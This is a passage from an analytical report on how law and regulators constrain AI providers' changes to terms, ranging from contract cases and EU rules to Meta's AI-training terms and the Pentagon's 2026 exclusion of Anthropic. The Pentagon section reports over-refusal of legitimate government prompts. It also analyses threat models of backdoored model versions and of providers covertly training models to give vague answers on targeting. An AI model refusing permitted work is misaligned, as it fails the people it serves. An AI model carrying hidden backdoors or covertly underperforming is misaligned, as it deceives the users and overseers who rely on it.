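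A company that reserves the power to change any term can also find that a court won't enforce the terms it wrote. *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009) arose after the video-rental company passed customers' film choices to Facebook, which showed them to the customers' friends. Blockbuster's terms required arbitration, but also let it change any term at any time. A federal court in Texas held that the promise to arbitrate was illusory, meaning that it did not bind Blockbuster. If an arbitration went badly, Blockbuster could have rewritten the clause and applied the new version to that dispute.

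This reasoning has influenced how companies write contracts. Anthropic's terms rule out retroactive changes, and OpenAI's exempt disputes that arose before an update. These provisions protect customers, but also the rest of the contract from the argument that succeeded against Blockbuster. The case does not help an insurer stop a price rise next month, because the Texas court struck out an arbitration clause and left Blockbuster free to change its service in the future.

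### How far good faith goes

American contracts also contain an implied duty of good faith, which forbids one party from using its discretion to deprive the other of what it bargained for. Two California decisions show how much this protection depends on the contract's wording. They matter because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use California law for their standard American contracts.

In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a bank told its credit-card customers, in a leaflet sent with their bills, that disputes would now go to arbitration. It relied on a clause that let it change the terms of their accounts. The appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration requirement. It reasoned that customers who accepted the clause would have expected changes only to subjects the contract already covered, such as interest and fees, and the contract had not mentioned how to settle disputes. A broader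 reading of the clause would have let the bank add almost any term.

*Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995) reached the opposite result. A record company had the right to market Tom Waits's recordings or to choose not to. When it refused a licence, the owner of the royalties accused it of bad faith. The court found that the contract expressly allowed the refusal. It also found that the company had given enough in return to make the contract binding without any extra limit on its discretion.

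Most provider changes look more like the second case. If the contract lets the provider modify the service and it does so for a business reason, the insurer would struggle to prove bad faith merely by showing that the change hurt it. The insurer would have a better argument if the provider used a clause meant for routine updates to impose a wholly new kind of obligation, such as letting the provider reuse the insurer's fraud rules. Even then, a business that received clear notice and kept using the service for months would have trouble claiming that it never agreed.

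### Promises about data already collected

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, takes a stricter view of retroactive changes to promises about data. It can act against deceptive practices and against unfair ones, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC's first case of this kind was against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course. Gateway had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information, including children's ages, to marketers. Two months later it rewrote its policy to permit this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC treated the original breach as deceptive and the retroactive change as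 unfair. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

Although the sum was trivial, the principle has lasted. A company may change its policy for data it collects from now on, but to use older data in a materially different way, it needs the agreement of the people who supplied it. An AI provider that announced in June that it would train on new claims could probably do so, provided its contracts allowed the change and its customers knew. To train on claims it had stored since January, it would probably need the agreement of those who supplied them. Anthropic's 2025 change for individual users followed this principle by covering only new conversations and old ones that users resumed.

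The FTC applied the principle to AI companies in two posts in early 2024. In January it warned companies that sell access to models that they could violate the law by breaking their confidentiality promises, whether made in a contract, an advertisement or a settings page. It specifically mentioned business customers, because a provider can learn about a customer's growth from its usage. In February it warned that quietly amending terms of service to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. The agency had already made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, starting with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. For an AI company, having to delete a model is a more serious threat than losing one customer's revenue.

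Posts by FTC staff are guidance rather than rules, and *Wired* reported in 2025 that the agency had removed some of its AI posts from that period. The FTC Act and the earlier settlements remain, but a customer cannot sue under the Act. An insurer can complain to the agency and wait for it to act, or rely on its contract and on state laws, which differ in how far they protect businesses.

Between two American companies, the law mainly requires the provider to give adequate notice of a change and keep the promises it has already made. It seldom requires the provider to justify a change that it announces properly and applies only to the future.

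### What European consumers can refuse

European law requires a reason as well as notice, at least when the customer is a consumer. The Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 covers standard terms that a consumer could not negotiate. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a supplier change the contract, or the characteristics of a service, without a valid reason stated in the contract. A clause allowing changes "at any time for any reason" is probably unfair under the directive, and a consumer can ignore an unfair term while keeping the rest of the contract.

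The Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 2022, deals with changes to the product itself. A company that supplies a digital service over a period may alter it, beyond what is necessary to keep it working as promised, only if:

1. the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
2. the consumer pays nothing extra;
3. the company explains the change clearly.

If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must also explain it reasonably far in advance. The consumer can then cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The directive generally covers people who provide personal data instead of paying, as well as paying customers.

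Someone in Spain with a personal ChatGPT subscription could use these rules to cancel it if OpenAI removed a model that mattered to them, but the directive would not normally force OpenAI to restore the model. A court would find it hard to decide whether a newer model is "worse", since a user may prefer an older model for its warmth even if the new one scores higher on every test.

Britain has similar consumer rules and has recently made them easier to enforce. Since April 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide cases and impose fines itself under most consumer laws, including the law on unfair contract terms, according to a paper for the OECD. Gordons LLP's *Large global technology company under investigation by the CMA* (2026) describes a company that gave existing subscribers AI features at no extra cost until their subscriptions ended, then enrolled them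 on a plan they had not originally chosen, which included those features. The CMA is examining whether the company gave them clear information before renewal.

None of this directly helps the insurer, because it buys the model for its business. A sole trader is usually in the same position, even though a freelance translator, for example, has no more bargaining power over OpenAI than a student.

### What European businesses can refuse

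National law gives some businesses more protection. German courts, for example, can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between companies, which is one reason a supplier might prefer another country's law to govern its contract.

When the insurer sends personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits the provider. A provider acting as the insurer's processor may use that data only on the insurer's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If it decides for itself how to use the data, it becomes responsible as a controller and needs its own legal basis. A provider therefore cannot give itself the right to train on policyholders' medical histories just by posting new terms. The regulation does not protect the insurer's fraud rules or pricing formulas if they contain no personal data.

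The EU's Data Act fills part of this gap. Article 13 covers terms about data access and use, and about liability, remedies and termination connected with data obligations. If one business imposes an unfair term of this kind on another, the term is not binding. The rule applies to contracts signed after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027 it will also cover many older ones, including those with no end date.

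A term counts as "imposed" only if the insurer tried to negotiate it and failed to influence it. The provider then has to prove that it did not impose the term. An insurer that clicked "accept" without objecting may not qualify, so an email asking for a change is worth sending, even to a provider that never negotiates with customers of that size.

A term is unfair if it departs grossly from good commercial practice and is contrary to good faith. Article 13 adds two lists. Some terms are always unfair, such as one that excludes liability for deliberate harm or gross negligence, or one that gives the stronger party the exclusive right to interpret the contract. Others are presumed unfair until the stronger party shows otherwise:

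- a right to use the other business's data in a way that significantly harms its legitimate interests, especially if the data include trade secrets;
- a right to end the contract at unreasonably short notice, considering how easily the other business could switch, unless there are serious grounds;
- a right to change the price or the conditions for sharing data substantially, when the contract neither gives a valid reason nor lets the other business leave.

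Article 13 would probably invalidate a clause that let a provider train on the insurer's confidential fraud rules without permission. It would have less effect on Anthropic's retention rule, which has a stated safety purpose. A provider can also avoid the third presumption in an open-ended contract by stating a valid reason, giving reasonable notice and letting the customer leave at no cost. The standard contracts already include most of these terms.

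The article's reach is also uncertain. It leaves the main subject of the contract, and whether the price is fair, to the parties. An AI service takes in data and returns data, but a slow decline in the quality of its answers is not obviously a change in "data access and use". Courts will have to decide how much of the relationship between a deployer and a model provider Article 13 covers, and whether it applies when the contract chooses California law. (The Data Act's separate rules on switching cloud providers belong to the regulation of dependence.)

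### The notice rule for platforms

The Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied in the EU since July 2020, contains rules that an AI deployer might wish for. A platform must give its business users at least 15 days' notice of a proposed change to its terms, and more if they need longer to make technical or commercial adjustments. They can end the contract before the change takes effect. Changes that don't meet these requirements are void, and retroactive changes are allowed only if they are legally required or benefit the business users. A platform that wants to stop serving a business must normally give 30 days' notice and its reasons.

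But the regulation covers only search engines and online intermediation services, such as marketplaces and app stores, through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. A model that sorts the insurer's claims internally is not covered, because it does not connect the insurer with consumers. If the insurer sold travel policies through an app inside ChatGPT, that part of OpenAI's business might well be covered, but the insurer's API account would still not be.

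In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the law, arguing that newer laws on digital platforms had largely overtaken it. A few provisions would survive for a transitional period. The law was still in force in June 2026, when Denmark used it against Meta.

The case concerned Clothing By Ros, a Danish clothing shop that sold through Facebook. Around 1 September 2023 hackers took over its page, and the shop contacted Meta immediately. According to the Danish Competition Council's *The Competition Council rules against Meta*, Meta promised to fix the problem, stopped responding, and then announced on 18 October that it would close the case. A lawyer and the police also contacted Meta without success. The shop complained to the Danish authority in March 2024. After the authority contacted Meta, the company restored access on 9 July 2025, more than 22 months after the hack.

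The Council held that Meta's failure to respond to repeated requests amounted to a decision to suspend the service, and that Meta was responsible for it, even though Meta had not decided to remove the shop in the usual sense. Meta had therefore broken its duties to give reasons and to handle complaints within a reasonable time. The ruling is useful to any business that loses an account through a platform's automated systems and cannot reach a person. It did not involve the 15-day notice rule, since Meta had not changed its terms.

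The consequences for Meta were mild. The Council ordered it to follow the rules in future, and Denmark can fine a platform only for disobeying such an order. The Council announced no compensation for a shop that had lost a sales channel for nearly two years.

### Meta's claim on its customers' websites

Meta planned to change its terms on 30 October 2026 for every business that uses its services, including those that only have a Facebook page. The new terms would have let Meta collect content from websites connected with a business account. According to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026), Meta could have used this content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

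A company that opened a page to advertise would therefore have given Meta rights over a website it ran elsewhere. Those rights might have covered an insurer's product descriptions and advice on burst pipes, but they could have covered everything a newspaper sells. Publishers feared that Meta would copy all their articles, photographs and videos, including those behind paywalls, and use them to build AI services that competed for the same readers.

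Meta revised the clause on 16 October, deleting the word "train" and limiting the use of the content to advertising and business products. It later postponed the terms to 20 November to give itself more time to explain them. EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) reports Meta's position that the edits did not broaden its existing rights and that websites could still use a robots.txt file to instruct its crawler, the program that collects pages.

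Those concessions gave publishers some protection, but less than they appeared to. A contract can let a company "develop" or "improve" an advertising product that runs on AI without mentioning training. As Colliander (2026) points out in *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta*, the assurance about robots.txt came from a spokesperson and did not appear in the terms. Meta could therefore have changed its crawler's behaviour later without amending them. The Norwegian publishers' association asked for a written promise to respect technical instructions such as robots.txt, a separate paid agreement for AI training, and no loss of reach for publishers that refused.

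Businesses could reject the terms only by deleting their accounts. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK was one of the companies taking Meta to court. When an NRK reporter asked the broadcaster's legal director, Olav Nyhus, why it did not simply leave, he replied that NRK has an obligation to reach the public and that the media now depend on these platforms to do so (Tomter and Aasen 2026, *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten*). A small newspaper in Røros, *Fjell-Ljom*, chose to leave and will permanently delete its Facebook page on 1 January 2027.

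### The Oslo injunction

Ten Norwegian media companies, including NRK, TV 2 and Schibsted, asked the Oslo District Court to stop the terms before they took effect. The court granted a temporary injunction on 28 October. The injunction prohibited Meta Platforms Ireland from introducing the change until a final judgment on whether the change was lawful, according to ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026).

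The court froze the terms under competition law until it could determine whether they were an abuse of a dominant position, as Dagens PS's *Norsk domstol stoppar Meta* (2026) reports. It accepted that the publishers risked losing control over editorial content they had built up over many years. Once Meta had collected the articles and used them in its products, a later judgment could hardly have undone that. This is a good reason to act early, and it would apply equally to a provider about to train a model on its customers' data.

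Contract law would have been an awkward basis for the same order, because Meta had announced the change weeks ahead, had not applied it yet and left every business free to close its account. In an ordinary market, that would usually be enough to make such a change acceptable. Under competition law, the test is instead whether customers can realistically leave, and whether the company is using its power over those who can't to impose terms they would otherwise refuse.

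Two days later, Britain's CMA (2026) opened an inquiry on the same basis into whether Meta's terms unfairly harm news publishers and other businesses that produce content. It must first establish whether Meta is dominant in any British market, and then whether the terms are an abuse of that dominance. Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026) notes that the inquiry covers the existing terms as well as the revisions, so Meta cannot end it just by withdrawing the new clause. Stanciuc's *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (2026) reports that Meta said it welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach".

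The CMA had faced a related problem in its *Investigation into Meta's use of data* (2023), where it accepted binding commitments on how Meta used data from its advertising customers. Advertisers could opt out of having that data used to develop Facebook Marketplace, where Meta might compete with them. The commitments covered advertising data but not the advertisers' websites, so they did not settle the 2026 dispute.

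In the first week of November, Meta paused all the changes and left its existing terms in force. The pause covered the commercial terms and the separate terms for product catalogues, self-service advertisements and AI-generated advertising material. Meta said it would keep consulting the affected businesses, and did not set a new date for the changes.

Sweden's competition authority, which had been receiving complaints from publishers since 19 October, then closed its own case on 10 November because the terms were on hold and the European Commission was already handling similar complaints. The authority took no position on whether the terms were lawful and can start again if Meta reintroduces them (Colliander, 2026, *Meta backar*). So far, no court or authority has ruled that the terms are illegal. The publishers won a delay, partly because they were numerous, well known and able to report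 on their own dispute.

An insurer would find it hard to bring a similar case against an AI provider. It would first have to show that the provider was dominant, which is difficult because several companies sell models of similar quality and customers on public gateways move between them within months. High switching costs may lock the insurer in without making its provider dominant in the whole market. Meta had power over publishers because it could reach readers they could not adequately reach through any rival platform, and it had power over the AI assistants on WhatsApp for the same reason.

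### Where the law leaves a deployer exposed

Nearly all these rules concern changes to an existing agreement, but a provider can often get the same result by attaching a new condition to a new product, as Anthropic did with its retention rule. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, updates did not apply to signed order forms, but an update about a service launched later took effect when the customer first used that service. Google Cloud likewise exempts new functions from its 30 days' notice.

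In *Douglas*, the customer did not know about the new terms and so had not agreed to them. An insurer that reads the conditions for a new model and then switches it on has agreed to those conditions. The law treats this as a new agreement, even if the provider is due to retire the old model in two months. An unfairness rule might still apply to the new condition if it is harsh enough, but the insurer could not argue that the provider had changed the deal.

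Changes in a model's behaviour are even harder to challenge, because the contract rarely describes how the model should behave. It may promise that the service will be available 99.9% of the time, but not that the model will sort 90% of claims correctly. Most providers disclaim any guarantee of accuracy. They have good reason to, since a provider doesn't know what the insurer's claims look like and can't test the model for every customer's use.

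Documentation sometimes supplies the missing promise. In its 2023 terms, OpenAI guaranteed that its services would broadly match its published documentation, so replacing a pinned version before its retirement date might have been a breach. But Anthropic promises only constant weights in its documentation, so if a new safety classifier reduced the insurer's accuracy, the service would still match its description.

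The insurer would also have to prove which part of the service had changed and that the contract covered that part. Statistical tests on the answers can't show this. The provider's logs might, but a customer with zero data retention may find that neither side kept the relevant prompts.

A customer that wins its claim may still recover little. The standard contracts of all four companies generally cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppose the insurer pays €60,000 a year for the model, and a breach causes it to sort 3,000 insurance claims wrongly. If reviewing and correcting each one costs €200, the insurer loses €600,000. The cap would limit its recovery to €60,000, and the provider's lawyers would argue that part of that sum was for indirect losses, which the contract excludes.

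A provider has a legitimate reason to cap its liability. If it charges a fraction of a cent to read a claim, it cannot insure every decision that customers base on the answer, and trying to would raise the price for everyone. But the cap also weakens the contract as a deterrent, because a lawsuit by the insurer adds at most a year's fees to what the provider would lose if its cheating were exposed. Article 13 prevents a provider from imposing a term that excludes liability for deliberate or grossly negligent breaches of its data obligations, so secretly training on the insurer's claims could cost it more. No equivalent rule covers an unannounced decline in how well the model sorts claims.

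## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude as a supply chain risk

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a large enough customer to negotiate its own terms with an AI provider. When it disagreed with Anthropic over two limits on the use of Claude, it excluded Anthropic under laws that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, although it could have ended the contract and bought another model. To defend the exclusion in court, its lawyers had to present a threat model in which the AI provider is the adversary. A federal judge in California rejected that threat model in August 2026, but a month later an appeals court in Washington accepted enough of it to uphold the exclusion.

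### Two limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under those limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

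In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, thought that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

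Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since compelling Anthropic to supply Claude implies that the Pentagon needs a product that the designation would label too dangerous to keep.

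Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

The designation soon worried deployers with no part in the dispute, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about it. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. The department later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic. But an insurer that also covered military bases, for example, would have had to decide within days whether to keep sorting household claims with Claude and risk its defence contracts.

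### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the newer law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The definition in the table's last column comes from that court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

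| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress drew up in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
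| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade how the system works | Surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate how the product works |
| Which court ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who won | Anthropic, on 27 August | The department, on 25 September |

Section 3252 uses "adversary" in its everyday sense. The department's 2012 instructions attribute the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Security engineers use the word in a sense much closer to the "any person" of section 4713.

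Both laws also require the head of the department to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Officials had rarely used either power. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, identified only one earlier case, in September 2025.

### What the department said it feared

The department's reasons are in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. It is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael described three ways in which Claude could fail the military:

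1. Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the department had crossed one of its lines.
2. Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data.
3. A new version could contain hidden biases or back doors that the department would be unable to find, because the technology is opaque.

All three are claims about capability, but Michael attributed the growth in risk entirely to Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat because Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had no more power over the model in March 2026 than when it won its $200 million agreement in July 2025, but the department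 had changed its mind about what Anthropic might want to do with that power.

Michael later traced the "approval role" to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department could get an exception to one of the limits, but only by calling the company in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation would see it as having to ask a supplier for permission.

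The episode over the military operation is less clear. An unnamed Anthropic executive remarked on the operation to a company that supplies the department with operational software. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Lin therefore treated the remark as a question that had no consequences. The appeals court's majority saw a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, and thought the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

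The majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. In the government's main example, from 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners to give the agency suitable access. The incident shows that a provider's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but the military's version of Claude had different safeguards.

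### Anthropic's answer

Two Anthropic executives said in written evidence that once the company supplies a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the department's prompts. They said the military's version, Claude Gov, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic doesn't receive the scores and the monitor can't block an answer. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

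Claude also couldn't drift, because a deployed model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the department and its cloud companies test each new model before they install it.

This arrangement gave the Pentagon much more protection than an insurer gets from an API, and put it in a position closer to that of a deployer that runs an open-weight model itself.

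The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and in the California case it stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" future versions before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy views.

The appeals court's majority gave a similar reply to Anthropic's evidence, saying that every new version carries the provider's choices about how the model should behave and that a buyer cannot stay on an old one. That is a fair description of the market. An army could keep a frozen model for a year, but its opponents would probably have better ones by then.

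But the reply also moves the danger to a stage that the department controls, since it decides when to install a new version and can reject one that refuses lawful orders in testing. That would leave only the faults its tests miss, which are a real concern. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every other company's model is also a black box, including those the department would buy instead.

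### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts and hacks rather than public positions on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Without the back-door allegation, its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a loss of trust. Lin observed that many of the department's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in asking questions and explaining its refusal in public.

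Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Much of her evidence was the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and in his memo, Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The department argued that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't believe this, because there was no sign that the department had considered the two limits a security risk until the dispute became public.

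The officials' conduct didn't suggest much fear of sabotage either. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

These facts make it hard to believe that the department saw Anthropic as a saboteur, but they are weaker evidence that it acted because of Anthropic's speech. A buyer might threaten the company, carry out the threat and keep negotiating simply because it badly wanted a contract for Claude without the limits. Lin considered the public insults and the timing decisive. Trump and Hegseth announced the measures the day after Amodei's public refusal.

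Lin also ruled for Anthropic on procedure. The government had barred the company from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond, and a response could quickly have corrected the mistake about the back door. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure would be enough, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

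### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had seemed more sympathetic to the department from the start. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. But the court sped up the case, and in its April order it asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

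On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. He began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it disapproves of. Those restrictions had already stopped some government work, and the argument over the military operation made future refusals harder to rule out. The majority held that this was enough under section 4713, because the statute applies regardless of Anthropic's motives, and a supplier that restricts its product for humane reasons can still "manipulate" how it works.

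The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive subversion, where a supplier makes a product do something its buyer doesn't know about, and that a limit Anthropic had stated openly in its contract was therefore outside the definition. The statute's wording gives her some support, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The phrase "any person" supports the majority's reading, since Congress could have written "adversary" again in 2018 but chose the broader term.

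The different definitions explain why one designation survived in court and the other did not, but not why the courts disagreed over the First Amendment. Lin judged a wider set of actions, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, whereas the appeals court reviewed one procurement decision. Even so, the two courts gave different accounts of why the department acted against Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the exclusion under section 4713 in place.

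On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat.

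The case was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

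### What a test without motive misses

The majority's approach is much like ordinary threat modelling, which also starts from capability. The harm may not depend on motive. If a model refuses to identify an incoming missile, the people in its path are in the same danger whether the refusal came from sabotage or from cautious training.

But engineers use a supplier's capabilities to decide which dangers to examine, and they examine the same dangers for every supplier in the same position. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests and decides what goes into the next version. If that capability is enough to make a supplier a risk, the department should exclude all of these companies. The majority needs another reason to single out Anthropic, and its reason is largely that Anthropic stated its limits and someone at the company asked about how they were applied.

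Such a test makes a supplier that states its objections look riskier than one that hides them. Suppose four companies that offer models to the military object to autonomous weapons. Two say so and refuse the contract term. The other two sign it but train their models to give vague answers when asked to select a target. A department that excludes companies for refusing the term removes the two whose limits it knew about and keeps the two that could surprise it in combat. The test would also miss a real saboteur, who would sign the term, and other companies with objections would learn to keep quiet.

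The department's defenders can reply that a refusal is still evidence, because a company that has declared certain lawful uses unacceptable is more likely to build that view into its next model than a company that has agreed to them. Anthropic also trains Claude on broad principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom, and nobody can list in advance every order that a model might treat as violating them. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a related point about the operational uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer also filed a brief supporting the department. The two contractual limits are imprecise too, and somebody has to decide when the analysis of intercepted messages becomes mass surveillance.

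This is a stronger argument for not depending on Claude than for treating Anthropic as more dangerous than a company that signed. In the California case, the government wrote that it feared hidden changes "regardless of" its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the term. If signing would not have reassured the department, not signing can't be very strong evidence of a plan to tamper with the model.

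An insurer choosing between providers can make the same mistake. Suppose one provider warns that its model won't assess arson claims, which are 2% of the insurer's work. Another gives no warning, but its model is unreliable on 1% of claims, scattered unpredictably. The first model is more restrictive, but the insurer can send every arson claim to its staff, whereas it won't know which of the second model's answers to check. In a threat model, a disclosed limit belongs among the constraints that the insurer can plan for.

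### Whether ending the contract would have been enough

The department's concerns called for different remedies, and most of them needed less than an exclusion from the whole supply chain.

| Concern | Evidence | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables or alters a running model | None, and the government dropped the point in California | None needed |
| A new version contains hidden changes | Possible with any provider | Test each version and reject doubtful ones |
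| Claude refuses a lawful task | Some refusals, including by the commercial version | Test on realistic tasks and keep a second model ready |
| The contract forbids a lawful use | Certain and openly stated | Buy another model for that use, or end the contract |
| Contractors build Claude into what they sell the department | Real, since several products relied on it | Bar Claude from named systems |

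The department could easily have ended the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement powers allowed it to remove Claude from its national security systems.

The best argument for going further than cancelling Anthropic's own agreement is that Claude reached the military partly inside other companies' products, and cancellation would not have removed it from them. If the software that plans a supply convoy runs on Claude, the department depends on Anthropic whether or not the two have a contract. Section 4713 expressly allows an agency to exclude a supplier from subcontracts for that reason.

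Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. Her answer is incomplete because the rule she cited as an example restricts only subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or barred. It also exempts commercial products bought off the shelf, and contractors might well have argued that Claude was one.

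The department's removal order covered all of its systems and every contract with its industrial suppliers. It could have written a narrower rule, such as one that barred Claude from weapons and command systems but let contractors use it to draft invoices. Under the order, a contractor has to find out whether any of its own suppliers uses Claude, and then whether another AI company might be excluded next. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, complains of this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

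The department hardly needed a remedy for the two disputed uses. Anthropic was refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, but the department could have bought a different model for both. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he "had many other vendors to choose from".

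## How regulators and public buyers treat dependence on a provider

The Pentagon excluded Claude to protect its own systems, but a regulator has to think about a whole industry. If 300 insurers sort claims with the same model and its provider adjusts a safety classifier, all 300 may start sending assault claims for investigation in the same week. Regulators call this concentration risk, the danger that a single supplier's failures or decisions will harm the many organisations that rely on it at the same time.

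### The cost that each deployer leaves out

Suppose 101 insurers use provider A, which has a 2% chance each year of a failure or sudden change that stops claim sorting for a week. An insurer hit alone would hire temporary claims handlers and lose €1 million. Because handlers are scarce, every other insurer hit in the same week would add €20,000 to that loss. A failure at provider A would hit all 101 insurers at once, so each would lose €3 million. At a 2% chance a year, each insurer's expected loss is €60,000 a year.

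An insurer that moved to B, an equally reliable provider with no other insurance customers, would cut its own expected cost to €20,000 and save €40,000. Its departure would also save each of the other 100 insurers €20,000 whenever A failed, which is worth another €40,000 a year to them:

100 × €20,000 × 2% = €40,000

If using B costs €50,000 a year more than using A, the insurer stays with A because it counts only its own €40,000. A regulator, which counts the full €80,000, would like the insurer to switch to B.

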